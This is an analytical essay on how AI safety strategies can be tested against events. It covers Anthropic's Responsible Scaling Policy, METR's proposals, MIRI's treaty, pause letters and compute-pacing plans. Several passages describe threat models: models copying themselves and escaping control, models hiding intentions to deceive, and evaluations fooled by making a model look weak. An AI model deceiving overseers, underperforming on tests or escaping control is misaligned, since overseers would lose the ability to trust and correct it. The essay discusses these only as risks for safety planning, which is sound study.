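# How AI safety strategies lose or keep credibility when their premises are tested

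## How a safety strategy can be tested

AI safety strategies are plans for lowering the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons or by escaping human control. Most depend on forecasts about people and institutions, such as that a company will keep a promise once doing so becomes expensive, or that a frightening incident will lead to a law. Since 2023, supporters of rival strategies have staked money, careers and public trust on such forecasts, and enough time has passed to compare many of them with events. The comparison is complicated because many people never wrote their forecasts down, and some who did worded them so that no event could contradict them.

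### Who is involved

Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the dispute concerns Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a document on how the company will handle catastrophic risks from its own models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that eleven others have followed.

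METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on a computer and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, and it was renamed in 2023. METR has also influenced the strategies it helps to test. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired Anthropic's own policy. METR reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models.

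The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make a smarter-than-human system pursue what people value. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of such systems. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that alignment would be a problem, and the institute began working on it. Its leaders grew pessimistic about the research around 2020, and since 2023 they have put much of their effort into warning the public and policymakers. The institute writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". Its staff have also drafted a treaty under which governments would hold back AI far beyond human ability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of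 Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's governance team published in November 2025 (MIRI, 2026).

Much of the argument takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI, while the Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. MIRI explained its change of direction on the Forum in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, and a reader asked how confident the institute was that a research organisation could make a difference in policy. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite on the Forum in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped to develop the original idea in 2023 and then led the work on the new version.

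Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that dates all nine versions. The main ones, with other events of the period, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the largest models |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's RSP, version 1.0 |
| 22 September 2023 | The letter's six months run out |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) publishes its case for such policies |
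| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP, version 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| November 2025 | MIRI's draft international agreement |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP, version 3.0 |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP, version 3.4 |

### Bets, premises and promises

A strategic bet is a plan for reducing AI risk that works only if certain predictions about companies, governments or technology come true. These predictions are its premises. Anthropic itself uses the word "bet". In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company says it builds a technology it considers dangerous because, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. One premise of this plan is that powerful AI is coming regardless. The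 plan also depends on premises missing from the passage, such as that a safety-focused company will stay that way under commercial pressure.

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which a plan's backers expect it to produce its result. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes one in which several developers adopt reasonably strong policies, then learn from following them while outsiders compare and criticise them. Eventually, more than one developer has a policy that works in practice, and regulators draw on the documents and on the people who ran the policies. MIRI's chain starts with public alarm and runs through governments to an international agreement. A chain becomes less likely to hold as it gets longer. If a plan has four links, each with an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 41 percent.

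Many of these promises are voluntary commitments, which companies make publicly and no law enforces. A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, has the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place, and will delay until we do". Karnofsky gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if", or tripwire, is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

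Anyone who relies on a promise of this sort is making a prediction, though the promise itself is not one. For instance, an employee might join a company believing that it will really stop. Some promises also contain an escape clause that lets the company relax a commitment if competitors do not follow similar rules, and anyone relying on such a promise also has to predict how the company will use the clause.

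### What makes a premise checkable

To be checkable, a premise needs a stated claim, a date or trigger, something that outsiders can observe, and a result that would count against it. METR's 2023 forecasts met only some of these conditions. METR thought it realistic to hope that "by a few months from now" more than one developer would have adopted a reasonably strong policy. That forecast has a claim and a rough date, and outsiders can easily see whether developers have adopted policies, though they may disagree about which ones are "reasonably strong". The last step was to come "at some point", so that forecast can come true but can never fail. METR did describe a result that would count against the plan as a whole, writing that such policies could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead.

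The promise that companies made in Seoul is easier to check. Sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of early 2025, and anyone can compare the list of signatories with the documents online. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve companies with published policies, and by then the number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty. Counting policies does not measure their quality.

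Dangerous capabilities are much harder to observe. In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes, reasonably talented novices would be given basic equipment and the AI model, asked to make and release a weapon, and compared with a group that has no model. Nobody can run this experiment, so evaluators use substitutes such as laboratory tasks with harmless organisms or, far more often, written questions. A model might fail these because it was prompted poorly, or pass because it had memorised similar material. Most substitutes are also easier than the real task, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, and the October 2024 entry covers one requirement that is easy to check and one that is hard. The company admitted finishing a round of tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed, which can be checked from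 the dates. It also admitted that its methods could not make confident predictions about the policy's sixfold safety margin.

An if-then commitment can test a prediction only if its trigger is set before the event. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a careful person in 2020 would have committed to a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It concludes that companies should pause, since models have now done that or nearly done it. This is a fair complaint about how easily people get used to things, but it doesn't test anyone's prediction, because nobody made that commitment in 2020 and it was worded after the models' behaviour was known.

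A demand should also be distinguished from a forecast. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute marked the end of that period in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). If laboratories ignored the call, that refutes only the signers who had expected them to comply.

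### Four possible outcomes

A hypothetical company, Alder, promises in January 2024 to hold back any of its models that scores above 60 percent on a named virology test until outside testers have tried for thirty days to break the model's safeguards and failed. A charity supports Alder on the premise that the company will keep this promise until the end of 2026.

Suppose a model scores 71 percent in March 2025. The premise holds if Alder then waits the thirty days, the safeguards survive, and the model goes on sale in May. It fails if Alder sells the model a week after the test.

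Suppose that no Alder model scores above 55 percent before 2027. The condition was then never met, so Alder has not broken its promise. But it would be a mistake to count this as a success, because the charity has learned nothing about how Alder behaves when a promise costs it money. The remaining possibility is that nobody can tell whether the condition was met. Alder might stop publishing scores, or replace the test with one whose results do not convert to the old scale.

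Real cases often give mixed results. If Alder withdraws its promise in February 2025, a month before the model that scores 71, the promise never comes due. The charity's premise still fails, because the charity assumed Alder would honour the promise until the end of 2026. If the charity had assumed only that Alder would not break a promise while it stood, its premise would have held. The exact wording of a premise therefore matters, as does the version of the document. METR edited its 2023 text a month after publication, when readers worried that it presented company policies as a good substitute for regulation, and kept a link to the original.

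### Revisions and excuses

When a premise of a safety strategy fails, the strategy's proponents can abandon it or revise it. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos developed a way to tell a productive revision from an excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he evaluated research programmes, each made up of a hard core of central claims that scientists are reluctant to give up and auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to observation. The core and the auxiliary hypotheses together predict an observation. If it does not occur, at least one of them must be false, but scientists cannot tell which by logic alone, and they normally keep the core and change an auxiliary hypothesis.

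Whether the change is legitimate depends on what it adds. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, considers a series of theories, each of which modifies the last to accommodate an anomaly. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts a novel, unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions are also correct. Lakatos calls a series progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Checking the first condition takes only logic and can be done at once, but checking the second may take an indefinite time. Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, contrasts Halley, who used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return some seventy-two years later, with Marxists who explained each failed prediction afterwards without making surprising new ones.

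The test carries over to strategies fairly well. Suppose Alder broke its promise. The charity could reply that Alder gave way only because its rivals faced no such delay, and predict that Alder will comply, at the cost of a quarter's sales, in the first year after a law binds them all. That prediction could also fail. If the charity instead replied that Alder's influence is working behind the scenes, it would be making no prediction that could fail. Campaigners for a halt can respond in the same two ways. Suppose they forecast that a serious incident would bring a law within a year, and the incident happens but the law doesn't follow. They can say how serious the next incident must be and by when a law should follow it, or they can say only that this one was not serious enough.

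Lakatos held that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating research programme, provided the record stays public. Copernicus's astronomy shows why such patience can be reasonable. It implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift as the earth moves, but nobody could detect the shift for nearly three centuries. Lakatos also held that a theory falls only when a better one replaces it. People choosing a safety strategy have less time than astronomers did, but this comparative standard suits them, because giving up one plan means adopting another, even if the new plan is to do nothing.

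### Cautions in reading the record

A bet can be wise even if the prediction behind it fails. Suppose a plan costs 10 million dollars and has a 30 percent chance of preventing 100 million dollars of damage. Its expected benefit is 30 million dollars, so it is worth funding even though it will probably fail. To show that the bet was unwise, a critic has to argue that the evidence available at the time pointed to much lower odds, or that a better plan was available. Lakatos judged astronomers this way. He thought they were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein's arrived, although Newton turned out to be wrong. Successful plans should be judged the same way, because a reckless plan can succeed by luck.

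Bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation as more of a strategy's premises fail. Someone who gives each of ten independent premises a 90 percent chance of being true should expect four or more to fail only about 1.3 percent of the time. This check requires people to record their odds beforehand, which they seldom do. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Williams and Freund wrote that they had "already thought" the company unlikely to pause. They may well have, but a belief reported after the event is weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

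Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened without a given strategy. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators might have written similar rules anyway, or stricter ones if there had been no company policies to borrow from. Direct evidence of influence, such as Anthropic's thanks to ARC Evals, helps establish that one step led to another, but not what would have happened otherwise.

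The surviving predictions are also a biased sample. People tend to remember forecasts that were vivid, came true, or embarrassed an opponent. Much of the early strategy was also never public. Karnofsky wrote in September 2024 that until then he had concentrated on discussing conditional commitments privately, including encouraging companies to adopt them. Wrong forecasts made in those conversations have probably left no trace, while correct ones were likely to appear later in the forecasters' posts.

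## The case for conditional commitments and safety-led companies

Anthropic's founders thought that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and in 2021 they started a company to build it. They expected others to build it anyway, and they believed a careful developer could make rivals' models safer as well as its own. Conditional commitments came two years later and were supposed to restrain this plan by letting the company keep scaling up its models only while its safeguards kept pace.

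### Why build it at all

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six months before the company's first RSP, makes the research argument. Many of the dangers that worried Anthropic most might arise only in systems near human level, so researchers with weaker models could not study them. Anthropic also held that some safety techniques work only with large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles.

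Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a US Senate forum in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that researchers who study a model's inner workings or change its training need to develop models in-house. This is true if the companies that own the best models restrict access to them, but less clearly true if those companies could be persuaded to give outsiders the access they need.

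Anthropic also considered the possibility that nobody could make very advanced AI safe. It wrote that its job would then be to gather evidence of the problem and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from developing such systems. It expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence. But it warned that this situation might look like one in which AI was easy to make safe until very powerful systems existed, so the alarm might come late or not at all.

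Building large models to study them could also speed up other developers, a trade-off Anthropic described as difficult. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after publicly available models had nearly caught up. Some supporters took this as a sign that the company would stay near the frontier without pushing it forward.

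### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped to influence its rivals through what it called a "race to the top". When Anthropic (2023) announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it suggested that if all frontier companies adopted such rules, competition would push them to solve safety problems. Suppose two companies each need better security before they may train their next model. If one finishes the work in four months and the other in eight, the faster one gains a four-month lead. Without the rule, the same work would only have delayed it and cost it money. This incentive depends on both companies having the rule, because if only one has it, that company waits while the other trains.

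In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a second mechanism that needs no shared rule. Many recruits, he says, chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he was defending a strategy he still considered sound. Recruits can also reward only what they can see, and while a candidate can easily find out whether a company has a safety policy, it is hard to judge whether the policy's thresholds are in the right place. Amodei also acknowledges that a company does more to improve its rivals' practices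 when it leads, but that leading accelerates the whole field.

The remaining reason was influence over law. Kaplan told the senators that RSPs could be a "prototype and test case" for regulation. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky argued that companies could try several approaches to testing and security and find out which were practical before a regulator settled on one. The British government had called for AI companies to publish policies of this kind. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it "would like to see all frontier developers adopt such policies" and that it was adopting its own unilaterally.

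### How the first policy worked

Version 1.0 of the RSP covered catastrophes in which an AI model directly causes harm that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs.

| Level | What the models can do | Main safeguards |
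|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; Anthropic placed Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided | Security that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to defeat, and that states could defeat only at significant expense; release only after experts have tried and failed to extract dangerous help |
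| ASL-4 | Not defined in 2023 | Not defined in 2023; Anthropic promised to define the abilities and the tests for them before it trained an ASL-3 model |

The safeguards fell into two groups with different deadlines. Containment measures, mostly security, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level, since a thief could misuse a dangerous model even if the company never released it. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

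Anthropic set a numerical capability threshold for self-copying. A model would reach it by passing half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to unprotected computers. To pass a task, the model had to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The five tasks in the document were placeholders that Anthropic expected to replace. The threshold for biological weapons was much vaguer. Anthropic was still working out with outside experts which abilities would matter, and it admitted that people disagreed about how an attack might happen, how much extra risk was significant and which tests to use.

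The tests were supposed to give an early warning. Anthropic would run them every three months and also each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvements in technique. The company aimed for a sixfold margin between the warning and the real danger. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the warning level is 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 396. The second test gives the warning while the model is still about a third short of the danger level. This arithmetic is sound, but the margin depended on how accurately Anthropic had estimated where the danger began.

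What happened after a warning depended on the safeguards:

- If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
- If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious.
- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and then resume.
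- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also said it would release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts failed to get dangerous help out of it with its safeguards switched on, after spending at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject. The company described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might begin to matter within a year or two. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

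Anthropic kept most of the decisions for itself. Its staff would judge whether a test had been too cautious, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that has a say in choosing the company's directors. But the first version of the policy was strict about competition. Anthropic would measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI, so that a rival's reckless release could not make its own model look harmless by comparison. It foresaw loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments.

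METR had recommended a much wider escape clause than Anthropic's. It would in some cases have let a company continue if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and believed that its rivals were creating unacceptable risks. The company would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anybody comparing the two texts in 2023 had good reason to think that ordinary commercial competition would not release Anthropic from its promise, but could also see that Anthropic was free to rewrite the document.

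### The arguments of October 2023

In October 2023, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Evan Hubinger publicly defended conditional commitments, and all three also wanted governments to act. According to METR, Christiano had supplied much of the idea's content. He thought AI developers were unprepared for very powerful systems and would eventually have to pause if their protective measures did not improve. He considered the risk at the time low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to danger. Writing the plan down, he thought, would create urgency inside the company and let outsiders debate whether it was adequate.

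Christiano estimated that a very good policy, carried out well, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected strong signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought companies with realistic requirements would then either manage the danger or pause. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. A tenfold cut would still only bring a 10 percent risk down to 1 percent, and he thought it fair to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of human extinction is not "responsible". He believed a lasting worldwide pause that included chip production would reduce the risk further, but thought it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because chips would keep accumulating, which could speed up progress afterwards, and development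 might move to countries with weaker rules.

His support depended on his belief that RSPs would make effective regulation more likely, by giving legislators working examples and making serious precautions seem normal. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

At the time, Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if such systems arrived soon on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone agreed with him, the world would pause AI development at once, perhaps for decades.

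But most people did not agree with him. Some thought the dangers were far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and others thought the risk was small enough that keeping America ahead of other countries mattered more. Karnofsky argued that all of them could still support a conditional commitment. In the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, he reasoned that people who expect dangerous models soon will expect the commitment to bring in strong safeguards soon, while people who expect them in the distant future, or never, will expect it to require little more than some testing. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that a pause might be needed at all, since they could revise the conditions later.

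The most attractive feature of conditional commitments is that people can agree to an if-then rule while they disagree about whether the "if" will ever happen. The strategy depends heavily on this agreement, but the agreement is useful later only if people also interpret the test results the same way, and those who started with different views of the risk may well not.

Like Christiano, Karnofsky thought regulation was necessary and should be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He saw a danger that governments would treat company policies as sufficient. He answered that legislators would treat those policies as a minimum if the public wanted strong rules, and that if it did not, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would still be far better than nothing.

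Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. In his view, people with no such condition want a permanent stop, and he sympathised with them but did not think a stop was realistic yet. He also thought companies would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so it made sense to ask them early for promises about models they had not built.

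Under Hubinger's plan, companies would first commit to stop at certain levels of capability. Governments would then turn the commitments into law, which he thought they do well when most of an industry has accepted a standard and a minority is ignoring it. The early rules would rely on tests of what a model could do if it tried, and he believed careful engineers could make those tests reliable. For later models that might be capable of taking control from people, developers would have to show that they understood the model well enough to rule out hidden intentions to deceive. Nobody knew how to do that in 2023, so Hubinger wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for this requirement, and he hoped researchers would fill it before it was needed. If they did not, the law would block further scaling until they did.

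Some critics immediately pointed out that politicians had become unusually receptive that autumn, with Britain about to host a summit on AI safety. They feared that governments would accept weak voluntary rules when they might have passed strong laws. Others said that tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Hubinger replied to the second group that a developer who truly understood a model would notice problems that the other tests had missed. That answers the objection only if such understanding is achievable. The first dispute depended largely on how willing governments were to act, which neither side could demonstrate in 2023.

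### What the strategy predicted

These writers mostly expressed hopes and made promises, and they gave few dated forecasts. But their plan still depended on several things, including companies being able to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. METR wrote that RSPs would halt development at the right time "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". It also worried about tests that constantly gave false alarms.

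The strategy's backers differed in how much their arguments depended on a company actually stopping. Hubinger's argument required it, since a policy that never stops anyone is not a pause. Christiano saw a greater chance of a pause as one benefit, alongside the urgency that a deadline creates. Karnofsky has since written, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He says fear of embarrassment would make companies work harder on safeguards even if their promises were not ironclad. But a company that finishes its safeguards in time has not shown that it would have paused otherwise.

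The table lists each prediction and the time or event at which it can be checked. Only METR's forecast about rivals had anything like a deadline.

| Prediction | When it can be checked | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can recognise when a model crosses a capability threshold | When a model first comes near one; Anthropic thought this could happen within a year or two of September 2023 | The developer cannot tell whether the model has crossed, or qualified experts who see the same results disagree |
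| A company that is not ready will delay | When a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are in place | The company goes on training or releases the model, or first removes the requirement |
| Rival companies will adopt similar policies | "A few months" after September 2023, for more than one company with a reasonably strong policy | Rivals publish nothing, or publish policies without specific thresholds, required safeguards and a commitment to delay |
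| A crossed threshold will create agreement about the risk | After a developer announces that a model has crossed, or may have crossed, a threshold | People who had doubted the danger still doubt it, and oppose the safeguards they had accepted in principle |
| Governments will make the rules binding | No date; on Hubinger's path, before any model could take control from people | Legislatures pass nothing, or pass laws under which each company still decides for itself when to stop |

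## The case for slowing or stopping AI by outside rules

Some people distrust conditional commitments because a company that writes its own safety policy can also change it. They want governments to set the limits instead, by law or by treaty. Their proposals range from a cap on part of each company's computing power to a worldwide halt.

### The letter of March 2023

In an early call to slow AI development, the Future of Life Institute published a letter demanding a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and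 outsiders would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue. The signers pointed out that society had already held back other technologies, such as human cloning.

The letter collected 31,810 signatures. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, founder of the AI research institute Mila, which announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also listed the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

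No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Six months would have been a short time for the work anyway, because nobody in 2023 knew how to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a very capable model was safe. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which has 134,015 signatures, sets no time limit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

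### Why competition wears promises down

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 million dollars a year. If both stop to finish their safeguards, or neither does, each earns 50 million. If only one stops, it earns 20 million and its rival earns 80 million. A company therefore earns 30 million more by continuing, whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that both stop. A law that fines a company 40 million for continuing makes stopping more profitable, provided the government catches every offender. If it catches only half, the fine has to exceed 60 million.

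Company leaders may also have an honest reason to keep developing AI, such as Anthropic's belief that careful developers should be at the frontier. An outside rule removes this reason because it stops their rivals too.

Laws can also change, because companies lobby to amend them and treaties expire. But a law is harder to rewrite than a company document, and it does not put the one company that obeys at a disadvantage, which is all the argument requires. Supporters of RSPs, including METR, also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, so the dispute was over whether company policies would help bring about strong laws or take their place.

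### Criticisms of the first policies

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, compared Anthropic's policy and METR's proposal with the way other dangerous industries manage risk. American regulators require a nuclear reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Anthropic had written only that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own, and Campos pointed out that this could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If a company calls an accident unlikely and it happens anyway, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was careless or unlucky.

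He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for their own estimates. Some put the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction above 1 percent, and the highest estimate was 5 percent. This was an informal poll of people who were already worried. Anthropic has used ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but so short a period is weak evidence against a risk of a few percent a year.

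Campos also thought the policies lacked any systematic search for dangers nobody had yet listed. He most sharply criticized METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause". He thought any company would probably see itself as the good one and its rivals as the danger. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

As a remedy, he proposed calling the documents "voluntary safety commitments" and stating in them that they were not a model for law. He also wanted companies to promise to follow much stricter rules if every other large laboratory did the same under reliable enforcement. This is also a conditional commitment, but it depends on what rivals do rather than what a model can do.

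One commenter agreed that the existing policies were inadequate but shared Christiano's hope that they would lead to better laws, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators reasons to revisit the subject. Campos expected dangerous systems to arrive before there was time for several rounds of revision.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, debated the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). Both called Anthropic's policy an IOU because the company had put off defining ASL-4, the level at which a model might escape human control. Greenblatt gave about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would write reasonably specific ASL-4 tests and safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly agreed with the estimate but was alarmed by the 40 percent chance that Anthropic would not. He feared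 that by the time the definition was due, so many safety researchers would depend on AI companies for their careers that few could object without putting those careers at risk.

Habryka would have preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which a company states when it will stop and when it will resume, but he doubted that even these would work. He thought researchers might roughly recognise danger in a model picked at random, but that a company with billions of dollars at stake would keep adjusting its model until it passed. Greenblatt thought good tests for dangerous abilities were possible, though he conceded that they might fail if someone tried hard to make a model look weak.

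### An argument from ordinary politics

Critics can reject self-regulation without expecting AI to escape human control. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside frontier companies with roughly the access of employees, and cited the supervisors whom governments place in banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf replied that banks have these supervisors only because the government requires them, and that the supervisors' power comes from the threat of heavy fines.

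Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn similar salaries from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic, he considers them hardly independent. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic is preparing to go public and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

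Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The example supports his point about money, since Enron paid its own auditor. It gives less support to his case for government mandates, because American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited. Requiring a company to hire an inspector is therefore not enough if the company chooses and pays the inspector.

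### Three ways to set a limit

MIRI wants the broadest restrictions, an international halt. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. People would keep the AI applications they already have. The halt would last until development could proceed without risking extinction, war or catastrophic misuse.

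The restriction on research matters because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in two recent models and estimated the computing power used to develop each. He concluded that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow such improvements much. Barnett also co-wrote MIRI's agreement.

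**Limits on computing power.** Other proposals leave AI research legal but ration the chips available for it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) proposes a hard cap on each company's total research computing, a rising tax on computing below the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI without halting it. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. A cap cuts the first share to 19 percent, and the company uses much of the freed computing power to raise the second to 51 percent. It keeps earning money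 from existing models while it develops new ones more slowly.

**A negotiated slowdown with China.** Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In July 2026 it published the scenario *AI 2040*, whose central proposal, Plan A, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

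1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is running.
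4. From the early 2030s they let companies train stronger models, under a shared ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, if they are very confident that the systems are aligned, they let them go further.

In the scenario, the deal with China comes before any serious American regulation. The group has since reversed that order. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four domestic measures:

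- a temporary pause in improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (for example 70 percent) and for published safety research (25 percent)
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to help with AI research
- a ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would judge

At the time, some of the team thought slowing down aggressively and immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good.

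By December the group's stated position was firmer. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement, which the group calls Plan S. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The group calls this fallback Plan B, and Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says that it includes sabotage.

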